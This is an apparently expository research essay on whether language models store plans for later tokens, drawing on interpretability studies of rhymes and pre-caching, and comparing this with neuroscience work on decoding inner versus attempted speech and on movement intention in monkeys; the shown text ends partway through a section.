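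A position in a language model can influence later text by two routes. Its final hidden state is used to produce a token, which becomes part of the text. Before that final state is computed, each layer also computes a key and a value from the hidden state that enters it, and the model stores both. A later position uses the key to determine how much attention to pay to the earlier one, and receives the value in proportion. If two runs of a model contain the same tokens, only the stored keys and values can carry a difference between the runs to later positions.

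Kaufman and colleagues had to estimate a readout, but researchers don't need to do so for this split. Changing the stored keys and values after the model has processed a position cannot alter the token it produced there. But the split separates routes rather than kinds of information. A hidden state at a middle layer feeds both routes, and the same direction in it may help to choose both the next word and a much later one.

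### One line break in a couplet

In the couplet "She felt a sudden sense of fright, / and hoped that dawn would end the night", the final hidden state at the line break has to produce "and". The model chooses "night" seven tokens later, at "the", where attention can read what the model stored at both the line break and "fright". A plan formed at the line break can reach "the" only through the line break's keys and values or through the words in between. If attention at "the" reads from "fright" directly, the model can rhyme correctly without using what it stored at the line break.

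Models seem to differ in which position they rely on for the rhyme. Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet that called for a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 63% of samples. The same replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, although probes could decode the rhyme at the line break. In a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that attend to both the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line. These heads contribute significantly only at certain positions, usually near the end of the line.

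Replacing a hidden state changes both routes, because the new state also feeds the layers that choose "and". A cleaner test, proposed here and not yet tried on couplets, would let the model finish processing the line break and then swap only the keys and values stored there. The experimenter would supply the same words, "and hoped that dawn would end the", in both runs and compare the probabilities of the possible rhymes. Any difference would have to come from the stored keys and values.

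Huang and Liu ran a test of this kind on numbers in *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026). They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. Increasing the activation of one neuron just before the answer changed it to 15. Both answers begin with 1, and they removed the edit before the model processed that digit, so the two runs then had the same text but different stored keys and values. Swapping all the affected keys and values at the edited position gave each run the other's second digit.

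The architecture guarantees that a complete swap has this effect, so the partial swaps are more informative. Within the two most influential layers, swapping only the values accounted for about 54% of the shift between 7 and 5, and swapping only the keys accounted for about 14%. The example shows that a stored difference can change a later token even when the current token is the same. But it tests only one token ahead, and the researchers created the difference themselves. They also chose the prompt because its answer switched, which happened in only one of the 199 conditions they had measured. On another prompt, the edit still influenced the second digit, but the answer remained 17.

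### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A stored value can help with a later word even if the model didn't compute it for that purpose. To predict "and", a model may need to represent that it is writing verse about a frightened woman, and the same information will help it predict "night" later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes pre-caching from breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes information to help with later tokens, even though it is irrelevant to the next one. With breadcrumbs, the information most useful for the next token also happens to be useful for later ones.

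Wu and colleagues separated the two by changing how models learn. In ordinary training, an error at one token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, which rewards storing information there that helps predict later tokens. Wu and colleagues blocked this signal in what they called myopic training, so each position learned only to predict its own next token. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but training never rewards storing information there for later use.

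They first built an artificial task that calls for pre-caching. At each step n the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It must output

yₙ = zₙ[sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ)xₙ

The sine of 10xₙ isn't needed at step n, but it may be needed in the next ten steps. If it is computed early, a later position doesn't have to compute ten sines at once. Linear probes showed that normally trained two-layer models did compute it early. The probes could not have derived the sine from xₙ, because xₙ has almost no linear relationship with sin(10xₙ). Even when p was 0.01, so that about 90% of the stored sines would never be needed, the normally trained model reached a loss of 0.096. The myopic model's loss was 1.10, and always answering zero would have given 1.26.

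Ordinary language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, which suggests that breadcrumbs provided most of that benefit. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so Wu and colleagues concluded that pre-caching matters more at larger scale. All these models are small by current standards. An average over 64-token passages is also weak evidence about rare cases such as rhymes, where storing something early might help most.

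Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, later found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for normal training. This may be partly because Wu and colleagues let later errors train the weights that compute keys and values, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal too. They also identified a third source of apparently useless information. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so something it learns because it helps at one position will also appear at others where it doesn't. Information that is irrelevant to the next word may therefore not be there to help with a later one.

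Rofin and colleagues also measured how individual features of Gemma 2 2B divide their influence between the next token and later ones. A feature here is a direction in the hidden state that a separately trained network has picked out. They removed one feature at one position, kept the text fixed, and calculated

Q = (total change in all later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and later predictions by 0.10 in total, Q is 5. Features with very high or very low Q were disproportionately related to code and other formal text. A feature with a high Q may not represent a plan for any particular word, since a feature that detects Python code could affect hundreds of later tokens.

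They then trained a linear map, much like a probe, to predict tokens up to five steps beyond the next one. The map relied more on features that mainly served the next token than on high-Q features. A probe that successfully predicts future words in ordinary text is therefore probably reading mostly breadcrumbs.

### How far ahead the information reaches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a model's processing of a prompt reveals about its later internal states. They trained small GPT-style models on separate tasks. For each prompt, a second network compressed the hidden states at all positions and all layers but the last into one code from a limited set. Another network did the same for the final-layer hidden state behind each token that the model went on to write. The researchers counted how often each pair of codes occurred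 together and calculated the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that codes a and b occur together, and the sum runs over all pairs. Mutual information is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. If each code has two equally likely values and the codes always match, the mutual information is one bit. The researchers divided each result by the largest in the same comparison, because the absolute values depend on the compression.

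In sentences generated from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's hidden states carried about later tokens fell to about a fifth of its starting value by ten tokens after the first generated one. It lasted longer in a path-finding task, where the prompt listed the connections in a network of numbered points and the model had to write a route from point 1 to point 2. On four-point routes, the hidden states carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, although the list of connections also leaves less doubt about the second intermediate point. On six-point routes, the information stayed comparatively high across all four intermediate points. Training models to predict several tokens at once made little consistent difference.

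For web text, the most recent 16 tokens of the prompt and the last layers were the most informative about the next few states, though earlier tokens still carried some information.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and their path-finding results show why. Each network had two correct routes and a decoy. When the model wrote one correct route, its earlier hidden states still carried more information about the other correct route than about the decoy: 6 to 8 times as much on short routes and 1.5 to 1.8 times as much on long ones. The model may have considered both routes, but the states held information about words it never wrote. The compressed states also included the lowest layers, which stay close to the words of the prompt, and in this task those words determine which routes are correct.

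### Measuring a plan beyond the current word

One improvement would be to ask how much a hidden state reveals about the later word once the next word is known:

I(hidden state; later word | next word)

If the hidden state at the line break predicts "night" better than the next token, "and", does, the state contains more than information about that token. But the extra information may be only the sound of "fright", which "night" rhymes with. Conditioning on all the text so far can't settle this, because the text completely determines the hidden state, so the state would add no information about "night" even if it carried a plan. Mutual information therefore can't establish that the state carries a plan, and researchers have to intervene on the state.

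It would also be a mistake to require that a plan have no effect on the next word, the way preparatory activity does not move the arm. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the plan for "accountant" changes the next word, and much of its influence passes through intermediate features rather than directly to the readout. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) goes further and counts a feature as planning only if suppressing it removes the later word and changes both the next token and at least one token in between. This criterion captures backward planning but excludes any plan that does not change the next word.

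A more suitable measurement, also a proposed one, would compare changes that have the same effect on the next word. An experimenter would alter one component of the hidden state at the line break, record how much the prediction of "and" changed, and then carry only the resulting keys and values into a run with the same second line. The experimenter would then measure how much the odds of one rhyme against another changed at the last word. The controls would be other changes to the same hidden state that alter the prediction of "and" equally. If the chosen change multiplied the odds of the other rhyme against the original by twenty, while none of a hundred controls more than doubled them, the hidden state at the line break would hold something that affects the rhyme beyond its effect on the current word.

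Rofin and colleagues compared next-token and later effects, Huang and Liu isolated the stored route, and Ma and Rui changed which rhyme a model wrote, but none of them combined all three. Even a positive result from a combined test would not show whether the model had stored the word "night" or only the sound that the last word must have. Telling these apart would require swapping between couplets that share a rhyme sound but end in different words.

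## How do speech decoders tell inner speech from attempted speech?

A language model may have stored the word "night" at the line break without being about to write it. People can also think of a word without trying to say it. Distinguishing the two matters for anyone who talks through a brain-computer interface, because a device that decoded every word they thought of would also speak the ones they wanted to keep private.

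*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) compares inner speech with attempted speech in four people with electrodes in motor cortex. Three, T12, T15 and T16, could still make sounds, but untrained listeners couldn't understand their speech. The fourth, T17, had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling the muscles. He breathed with a ventilator and could move only his eyes.

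### Decoding words that nobody is trying to say

The researchers chose seven common one-syllable words, including "though" and "were", that shared no speech sounds and took about equally long to say. The participants tried to say the words aloud, mouthed them, listened to them and read them silently. They also used inner speech, which means imagining words without trying to speak, in three ways: they imagined the movements of speaking, the sound of themselves speaking, or the experience of listening. For attempted and inner speech, the word appeared above a red square. When the square turned green, the word vanished and the participant began.

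For each activity, a simple decoder predicted the word from half a second of recordings by a single 64-electrode array. The best half-second differed between people and activities, so the researchers chose it using only training trials (nested cross-validation). Chance accuracy was one in seven, or 14.3%.

When T12 tried to speak aloud, the decoder identified 97.9% of the words, and when she imagined the movements of speaking, it identified 72.6%. For T16, it identified 80.0% when she tried to speak and 92.1% when she listened. In three participants, electrodes in the lower part of area 6v, a region that helps control the face and mouth, gave above-chance accuracy for all seven activities. Inner speech was harder to decode in some people than in others. The New York Times (2025) reported that the seven-word decoder did little better than guessing for one participant.

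T16's result shows that accurate decoding is weak evidence of intention. The decoder, which used electrodes in her motor cortex, was highly accurate even though she was only listening to a recording.

### One code at two strengths

Kunz and colleagues considered two explanations for how the same patch of cortex could represent a word without moving the mouth. Inner and attempted speech might occupy perpendicular subspaces, as preparation and execution do in reaching. Or they might share a subspace, with inner speech too weak to cross the threshold for movement, an explanation that had failed for reaching.

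To compare them, the researchers averaged the neural activity for each word and subtracted the average across all seven words, leaving only what was specific to that word. They then correlated these patterns between activities, using an estimator that corrects for noise. Noise pulls correlations towards zero and could have made a shared code look like two separate ones.

The correlations were high on every array compared except one of T17's. Inner speech also produced smaller differences between words. In T12, the average distance between two words' patterns during imagined movement was about 52% of the distance during attempted speech. At that ratio, if trying to say a word raised one neuron's firing by 10 spikes per second and lowered another's by 4, imagining the word would change them by roughly +5 and −2. A decoder trained only on attempted sentences also decoded inner sentences better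 than chance, as we would expect if attempted and inner speech share a code.

These results favour the threshold explanation but don't prove that a threshold keeps the mouth still. The shared activity might instead represent the sound or movement a person has in mind, with a gate further downstream controlling whether the muscles receive a command.

The results also don't contradict the findings on reaching, because imagining an action isn't the same as preparing it. Elsayed and colleagues compared a monkey's activity before a reach with its activity during the reach, while Kunz and colleagues compared imagining a word with trying to say it. *Watch, Imagine, Attempt* made the equivalent comparison for reaching in two people with paralysis, and found that watched, imagined and attempted reaches produced overlapping but distinct patterns in motor cortex. The speech and reaching results may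 therefore differ more because imagining differs from preparing than because of the body part involved.

Speech has its own preparatory activity. Abramovich Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, recorded two people as they prepared to say sequences of speech sounds. The activity encoded several upcoming sounds at once, but when the sequence had more than one word, it mostly encoded the first. Duraivel, Rahimpour and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neural processes link speech planning and execution*, found that planning also involves separate prefrontal sites, which encode speech units of different sizes before motor regions produce a continuous sequence.

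### Why the first experiment could have missed an intention

Kunz and colleagues recorded each activity in its own blocks of trials. Neurons' firing rates drift over a session, so the researchers subtracted each block's average before analysing it. Suppose an electrode averaged 20 spikes per second in a block of attempted speech and 15 in a block of inner speech. The difference could be drift or a real signal that the person was trying to speak. Subtracting the averages removes both, but if the researchers had left the averages in, they couldn't have told drift from signal.

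The first experiment could therefore compare the patterns for different words, but not the overall level of activity in attempted and inner speech. An earlier conference abstract on this work, *Representation of verbal thought in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Meschede-Krasa and colleagues, 2024), reported that neural activity in the two differed mainly in strength, but any constant offset between them would have gone undetected.

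A follow-up experiment mixed attempted speech, inner speech and listening at random within each block. Drift then affected all three about equally, so it could not explain a consistent difference in their averages. Block designs have also produced misleading results in EEG, which records brain activity through the scalp.

### The motor-intent dimension

In the interleaved trials, activity for inner speech was offset from activity for attempted speech in all four participants. When the researchers plotted the average activity for each word in three dimensions, the seven inner words formed a smaller copy of the arrangement of the seven attempted words, shifted to one side. They called the direction of this shift the motor-intent dimension.

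To calculate it, they averaged all the attempted trials into one vector, **a**, and all the inner trials into another, **b**. Both averages cover the same seven words, so differences between words largely cancel out. The motor-intent dimension is the direction from one average to the other, scaled to length 1:

**v** = (**a** − **b**) / |**a** − **b**|

They removed it from each trial's activity **x** by subtracting the part that lies along **v**:

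**x**′ = **x** − (**x** · **v**)**v**

Suppose there were two measurements instead of the 128 from each array, with **a** = (10, 6) and **b** = (6, 3). Their difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so **v** is (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the component along **v** turns both averages into (0.72, −0.96), which removes the offset. If two words differ by (3, −4), that difference is at right angles to **v**, so it does not change.

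In T12, T16 and T17, the shift between attempting and imagining a word was about as large as the distance between two different words. In T15 it was larger. The researchers then trained a decoder to choose among all 14 combinations of word and activity, with and without the motor-intent dimension. Removing that dimension left word accuracy about the same but made the decoder significantly less accurate at telling attempted from inner speech in every participant. It more often confused an attempt to say a word with inner speech of the same word. It could still separate the two to some extent, possibly because inner speech was weaker.

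Some loss of accuracy about the activity was inevitable, since the procedure deletes the average difference between the activities. Word accuracy survived, which is more informative because it means that the signal for trying to speak carried little information about which word. The loss in activity accuracy may also be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers calculated **a** and **b** from all the trials, including the test trials. Once the two overall averages are identical, any small difference left in the training trials has to be balanced by an opposite difference in the test trials, which misleads the decoder. This effect shrinks as the number of trials grows.

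"Motor intent" is also an interpretation. Anything that consistently differs between trying to speak and imagining speech will contribute to **v**, including effort, breathing, the sound of one's own voice and the feeling of a moving tongue. The best evidence against some of these comes from T17, who couldn't move his mouth or make a sound. His attempted and inner speech were still separated in the same way, which feedback from speaking can't explain, but effort or memory of which instruction he had received still could.

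### Inner speech that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, the participants imagined particular words on instruction. To test whether a decoder could also pick up spontaneous inner speech, Kunz and colleagues gave T12, who could still use her hands, a task that seemed unrelated to speaking. She saw three arrows, remembered them through a delay, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers expected her to memorise the arrows by silently repeating something like "up, right, up".

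They trained decoders on the two seconds before she moved. Each decoder had to distinguish two sequences that differed in only one position, so chance was 50%. Decoders using electrodes in lower 6v performed above chance for all three positions.

The decoders could have been detecting the planned hand movements or the shapes of the arrows, so the researchers added two controls. In one, T12 saw a single arrow and made one joystick movement. This used the same kind of cue and movement but required hardly any memorising. In the other, she saw a drawing made of three connected lines and reproduced it with a pen. This required a sequence of movements, but the drawing was easy to remember as a picture. Decoding from lower 6v was no better than chance in either control.

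A failure to decode is convincing only if the experiment could have detected a signal. T12's electrodes in upper 6v, which pick up signals related to hand movements, provided that check. Decoding there was similar across all the tasks, particularly for the first position, so the control tasks did produce decodable movement signals, just not in lower 6v.

The most direct test kept the cues and movements the same and changed only how T12 remembered the arrows. Decoding from lower 6v was significantly better at all three positions when she used words than when she used a mental picture and suppressed inner speech. She made no errors with either strategy. Decoders trained on her attempts to say direction words also performed above chance during the delay when she remembered the arrows in words. The effects were weaker in T16. They appeared only after the go signal, and in the task without instructions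 about strategy, they appeared only for the first position.

In the counting task, participants T15 and T16 looked at a ten-by-ten grid of coloured shapes and counted the 10 to 20 shapes of one kind. A decoder trained on instructed inner speech turned their brain activity into speech sounds, and a language model turned the sounds into words. An ordinary language model would have been a serious confound because it has learned that "three" often follows "one, two", so it could produce a rising count from noise.

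The researchers therefore used a model that could output only the words "one" to "twenty" and selected each word independently. Because the output was always numbers, only their order was informative. The decoded numbers rose by an average of 0.48 per position in T15 and 0.33 in T16. Perfect decoding of someone counting in ones would give 1. The numbers did not rise when the researchers applied the same method to recordings of instructed inner sentences, joined to match the length of the counting trials.

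They also repeated the analysis with the ordinary large-vocabulary model to see how often it produced number words. It produced an average of 0.45 number words per counting trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16, compared with 0 and 0.09 when the participants imagined sentences. Most of the count was therefore missing from its output.

### From seven words to sentences

For sentences, the decoder estimated the probability of each of 39 speech sounds, plus silence, every 80 milliseconds, and a language model found the most likely words. The researchers measured performance by word error rate:

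word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the prompt

If the prompt is "I need good music" and the output is "I need good news", the rate is 25%.

| Vocabulary | Participants | Word error rate for inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | T12, T15, T16 | 24%, 14% and 33% |
| 125,000 words | T15, T16 | 26% to 54% across three sessions |

The participants read sentences on a screen and then imagined them at their own pace, while the decoder worked in real time. It was trained on up to an hour of inner speech and a larger amount of attempted speech, which was useful because the brain represents the two in similar ways. The language model also improved the results by favouring likely English, so these rates don't measure how well sentences can be decoded from brain activity alone.

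Spontaneous thought was much harder to decode. When the participants were asked to think about something verbal, such as a favourite film quote, the decoder produced an average of 22.3 words per trial for T15 and 9.3 for T16. But it also produced 5.8 and 4.6 words, respectively, when they tried to clear their minds. Some of those words may have been stray inner speech and others decoder errors, but the researchers couldn't tell which were which. Most of the output was gibberish. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, who was not involved in the study, told The New York Times that it was "mostly garbage", and doubted that much spontaneous thought takes the form of sentences.

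Kunz and colleagues also say they could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. They caution that four participants are too few to know how widely the results apply, especially since people differ in how much they use inner speech.

The researchers also tested two ways to keep inner speech private. In the first, they added inner speech, labeled as silence, to the training data of an attempted-speech decoder. The decoder then mostly ignored inner speech and handled attempted speech about as well as before, though they tested this only on recorded data. The second was a password for people who want to communicate by inner speech. T12's decoder was meant to turn on only when she imagined "chittychittybangbang", and it correctly turned on or stayed off in 79 of 80 real-time trials.

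### Inner speech outside motor cortex

In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, Wandelt, Bjånes and colleagues (2024) recorded from a region towards the back of the brain that helps process the sounds of words. The two participants had spinal injuries but could speak normally. The study used six real words and two invented ones, "nifzig" and "bindip", so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

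In recorded data, the decoder identified 55% of the first participant's inner words and 24% of the second's. In real time it identified 79% and 23%, where the 79% comes from runs with at least 16 training examples per word. The decoder did worse with the second participant even though the researchers recorded more neurons in him, an average of 80 per session compared with 33 in the first. They had positioned the electrodes using brain scans made during grasping tasks, so the electrodes may have missed the part of the region most involved in speech.

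Inner and spoken words shared a code, as in motor cortex. A decoder trained on the first participant's inner speech worked about as well when he spoke aloud. It also worked when he first read the word, but much less well when he heard it. He may have silently pronounced the words as he read them.

However, the order of events in each trial makes these results harder to interpret. The participant saw or heard a word, imagined saying it for 1.5 seconds, paused for half a second, and then said it aloud. He always knew he was about to say the word he was imagining, so some of the supposed inner speech may have been preparation for speaking. In the real-time test, feedback on the screen replaced the spoken part and the decoder still worked, which partly answers this objection.

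The experiment also couldn't have isolated a motor-intent dimension, because inner speech always came before spoken speech. A difference in average activity between them might only reflect how much of the trial had passed.

To check that participants weren't moving their mouths during inner speech, Wandelt and colleagues recorded from the part of the brain that receives sensations from the body. Activity there rose when participants spoke aloud but not during inner speech. But the electrodes were in the arm and hand area, and their signals didn't distinguish the words even when participants said them aloud. They would probably have detected obvious speech movements, but perhaps not very small ones.

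### Words a model represents but doesn't write

Hanna and Ameisen report that the "accountant" features that push Qwen-3 models towards "an" seem simply to represent the planned word and are not specific to planning. Their automatic search could also accept a feature that responds to any mention of accountants. A feature qualified if it was active at the end of the prompt and either raised the planned word's score or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

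This doesn't undermine their evidence that the features matter in the test sentences, where setting them to zero made the models less likely to write "an" when it was correct. But it means that finding an "accountant" feature active in some other text is not enough to conclude that the model is going to write "accountant", because the model may be in the same position as T16 when she was listening.

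Amplifying a feature gives weaker evidence than removing it. In sentences where the models had wrongly failed to write "an", Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features' activity by five, and the models did much better. This shows what the features can do at a strength they did not originally have. If the threshold explanation is right, amplifying someone's inner speech enough would also move their mouth, but that wouldn't show they had been about to speak.

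In some couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that raise the score of one rhyme, such as "night", before it is due. These look more like a counterpart of attempted speech, because they are defined partly by their effect on the output. A researcher would still have to check that they stay inactive when the model represents "night" but is going to write something else.

The control for this would use the same word in different roles. Suppose that a couplet begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and that one of these instructions comes before it:

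| Role of "night" | Instruction | Last word |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | End the second line with "night", not "light". | night |
| Rejected | End the second line with "light", not "night". | light |
| Mentioned | This poem is called "Night". End the second line with "light". | light |
| Considered | End the second line with either "night" or "light". | the model's choice |

The first two instructions contain the same words, so a probe can't distinguish them by detecting which words are present. Half of the prompts should name the unwanted word first, so that the probe can't use word order either.

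The researcher would train a probe on ordinary couplets and then apply it at the line break in all four conditions. Suppose its top prediction is "night" in 60% of the couplets the model goes on to end with "night". If "night" is also the top prediction in 55% of the couplets where the model has to avoid it, the probe is mostly detecting that the word is present. If it is the top prediction in only 5% of those couplets, the probe is detecting something more closely tied to producing the word, although that could still be the instruction itself.

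The "considered" condition helps with this last problem because the prompt doesn't specify which word to use. This condition needs many different first lines, since repeating a prompt only reproduces the same hidden state. The model should also write its most probable token at each step, so that the rhyme doesn't depend on random sampling.

The order of the prompts doesn't matter for a language model, because its weights are frozen. The equivalent of a block is a template. If every "produced" example is a couplet and every "mentioned" example is a news article, a probe can separate them by genre. Each word should therefore appear in each role in each kind of text, and the test should use words and templates that were not in the probe's training data.

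With such a data set, a researcher could look for a counterpart of the motor-intent dimension by subtracting the average hidden state for rejected words from the average for produced words, using only training examples. Kunz and colleagues' participants had one word to deal with in each trial, so a general signal for trying to speak, together with the identity of the word, specified what they were trying to say. A direction shared by all words would not be enough for a prompt that names both "night" and "light", because the signal has to be tied to one of them. The researcher would also have to test whether the model's activity distinguishes "night" as the word to write from "night" as the word to avoid, when the model will write one of the two in either case.

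Models will sometimes write the rejected word despite the instruction. These trials are worth keeping as a separate group, although Wandelt and colleagues discarded the three trials in which a participant accidentally spoke during inner speech. If the probe's output matches the word the model writes in these trials, the probe is unlikely to be detecting only the instruction.

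## Is the decoder reading the plan or only the cue?

An instruction to end a line with "night" specifies what a model should write, just as the target in a delayed-reach task specifies where a monkey should reach. If the target is a light on the left, the monkey remembers the light, attends to the left and plans to reach left while it waits. A decoder that predicts the reach could be using the memory, the attention or the plan.

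For two decades, neuroscientists disagreed about whether activity in the posterior parietal cortex, a region between the brain's visual and motor areas, reflected a movement or the cue for it. In a doctoral thesis, Batista (1999) recounts that Vernon Mountcastle and his co-workers argued in 1975 that the region's neurons command movements, because many of them fired far more when a monkey reached for something than when an experimenter moved its arm. Three years later, Robinson, Goldberg and Stanton argued that the activity reflected visual attention. Both groups had seen the neurons fire most during visually guided movements towards a goal, so settling the argument required tasks that separated the cue from the action.

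### One target, two movements

In 1997, Snyder, Batista and Andersen published an experiment of this kind, which Batista's thesis reprints. A monkey kept its eyes and one hand on the central button of a panel while a light flashed for 150 milliseconds at another button. A red flash meant to look there, and a green flash meant to reach there without looking. The monkey then had to wait 1 to 1.6 seconds before moving. It had to remember the location in either case, so a neuron that represented only that location should have fired equally before both movements.

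Of 652 neurons, 373 varied their firing during the wait with the direction of the coming movement. Among these, 47% did so only before reaches and 21% only before eye movements. The others might have represented attention or memory, but the monkey might also have prepared both movements and carried out only one. To test this, the researchers flashed a red and a green light on opposite sides at the same time, so that the monkey had to look toward one and reach toward the other. Of the other neurons they tested this way, 62% followed only one of the two movements, which raised the share of movement-specific neurons to 84%. Researchers can therefore also mistake a plan for attention when the animal never carries the plan out.

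The colours introduced a new confound, since a "reach" neuron might be responding to green rather than to the planned reach. Snyder and his co-workers addressed this by showing that the two kinds of neuron were concentrated in different areas. Eye-movement neurons outnumbered reach neurons by about five to one in the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, while reach neurons outnumbered eye-movement neurons by about nine to one in a nearby area now called the parietal reach region. Neurons that responded only to red or green would be unlikely to cluster this way.

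Error trials offer a more direct test. One monkey had not yet learned what the colours meant, and for one day of training it looked at green targets and reached for red ones, the reverse of the correct rule. A neuron in the parietal reach region fired before the mistaken reaches but not before the mistaken eye movements, so its firing followed the action, not the colour. However, this was a single neuron, and the monkey made only two errors of each kind towards the relevant location. Once trained, the monkeys almost never made the wrong type of movement, so there were few errors to study.

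Another way to compare attention with intention is to decode both. Quian Quiroga, Snyder and colleagues (2006), in *Movement Intention Is Better Predicted than Attention in the Posterior Parietal Cortex*, treated the location of a visual target as a marker of where two monkeys were attending. They predicted target locations significantly less accurately than they predicted planned movements to the same locations.

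### Reaching away from the cue

Researchers can also keep the type of movement the same and change its direction relative to the cue. Crammond and Kalaska (1994, *Modulation of Preparatory Neuronal-Activity in Dorsal Premotor Cortex Due to Stimulus-Response Compatibility*) recorded from two monkeys in a task where the cue's position did not always match the direction of the reach. They found that preparatory activity differed depending on whether the two matched.

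Gail and Andersen (2006), in *Neural Dynamics in Monkey Parietal Reach Region Reflect Context-Specific Sensorimotor Transformations*, trained monkeys to reach either to the remembered position of a cue or to the opposite side. A colour indicated which rule applied from the start of each trial. The parietal reach region represented the cue's position only weakly and briefly. From the end of the cue onwards, it mainly represented where the hand would go. This representation developed later when the monkey reached away from the cue, in line with a difference of 40 to 50 milliseconds in reaction time.

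Gail and Andersen could also decode the rule before the cue appeared. The monkey then knew whether it would reach towards the cue or away from it, but couldn't know the direction of the reach. Neural activity can therefore relate to a coming action without specifying the movement.

A little arithmetic shows why this design is useful. Write −1 for left and +1 for right, and write +1 for the rule "towards" and −1 for "away". Then

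reach = cue × rule

If the cue and the rule are each coded as +1 or −1 and their product gives the direction, either one alone predicts the direction only half the time. A linear decoder given both numbers still can't get all four combinations right, because no weighted sum of them always has the correct sign. So if a linear decoder of neural activity gets all four right, the brain must already have combined the cue with the rule. A more flexible decoder could do the multiplication itself, and researchers might then conclude that the brain had formed a plan when it had not.

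The timing of the recording also matters. *Dynamic spatial coding in parietal cortex mediates tactile-motor transformation* summarises earlier experiments in which parietal neurons first encoded the cue's location and later switched to encoding the movement's goal. A decoder trained on the first few hundred milliseconds of activity might therefore detect the cue, while one trained on later activity from the same neurons might detect the plan.

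Gertz, Lingnau and Fiehler (2017), in *Decoding Movement Goals from the Fronto-Parietal Reach Network*, controlled this timing in people by giving the rule either before or after the wait. While people waited for the rule, they knew where the cue had been but not where to reach. Brain scans showed that premotor and parietal areas encoded the movement goal.

### A free choice under an identical cue

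In all these tasks, a cue still tells the subject what to do. Cui and Andersen (2007), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Encodes Autonomously Selected Motor Plans*, removed that instruction in half the trials. Two monkeys saw a red and a green light come on together at one button for 600 milliseconds. In a quarter of trials, only the red light then stayed on, which meant "look", and in another quarter only the green light stayed on, which meant "reach". In the other half, both lights went out and the monkey could choose either movement. The trial types came in random order, so the monkey had little reason to decide before the lights changed.

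The experiment needed monkeys that sometimes chose to look and sometimes chose to reach, so the researchers had them play a game against a computer. On free-choice trials, a monkey earned a reward only if its choice matched the computer's. The computer checked the monkey's last five choices at that target for patterns and biased its own choices against them. After three to six months of training, the monkeys looked and reached about equally often, in an unpredictable order. The game also kept the expected reward for the two movements similar, which matters because reward expectation changes the firing of parietal neurons.

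Cui and Andersen recorded 100 neurons in LIP and 91 in the parietal reach region. For each neuron, they counted spikes in the 200 milliseconds centred on the go signal and calculated a choice probability. This is the chance that the neuron fired more in a random trial where the monkey chose to look than in a random trial where it chose to reach, with ties counting as half. A neuron that carries no information about the choice scores 0.5.

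The average was 0.596 in LIP and 0.358 in the parietal reach region. An average LIP neuron fired more before an eye movement in about 60% of such pairs, and an average reach-region neuron fired more before a reach in about 64%. Both effects are modest for single neurons but clearly different from chance. The averages included every neuron the researchers isolated in the task, whether or not it distinguished the two movements. About 95% of movements began after the counting window closed, so execution activity probably explains little of the difference.

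The lights were identical whichever movement the monkey chose, so memory of the cue can't explain the result. Attention is harder to exclude, because a monkey might attend more closely to a target it is about to look at. Cui and Andersen reply that the target of a reach also attracts attention, yet LIP activity fell to its resting level when the monkey chose to reach. They add that if a kind of attention exists only as part of preparing a particular movement, the difference between attention and intention is only one of terminology.

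The monkey's recent choices are another possible confound. If they influenced its next choice, a neuron that tracked them would predict that choice too. But a memory of previous trials should be present from the start of a trial, and choice probabilities were close to 0.5 before the lights came on and for some time afterwards. A small bias appeared late in the cue period, and most of the difference developed after the lights went out. The two areas also had opposite preferences, which a general effect of reward or uncertainty would not easily produce.

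On the instructed trials, however, about as many LIP neurons preferred reaches as eye movements, so the area's average activity did not distinguish the two. The target stayed lit during the wait on those trials but not on free-choice trials, and the chances of reward also differed. What LIP activity reveals about a coming movement may therefore depend on the task.

Dash, Ferrari and Wang (2024) tried a similar design with speech. In *Neural Decoding of Spontaneous Overt and Intended Speech*, they asked seven people to say "yes" or "no" at random, every four or five seconds, without any cue. They recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Their decoder identified 90.40% of the words from recordings made during speech and 67.19% from the period just before the sound began, where chance was 50%. The decoder couldn't have been detecting a cue, because there was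 none, but the researchers acknowledge that movements made before the sound may have helped it.

### The same prompt gives the same hidden state

Free choice works as a test because the monkey's brain activity differs between trials even when the lights are the same. A language model's activations at the end of a prompt are the same each time the prompt is repeated, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware.

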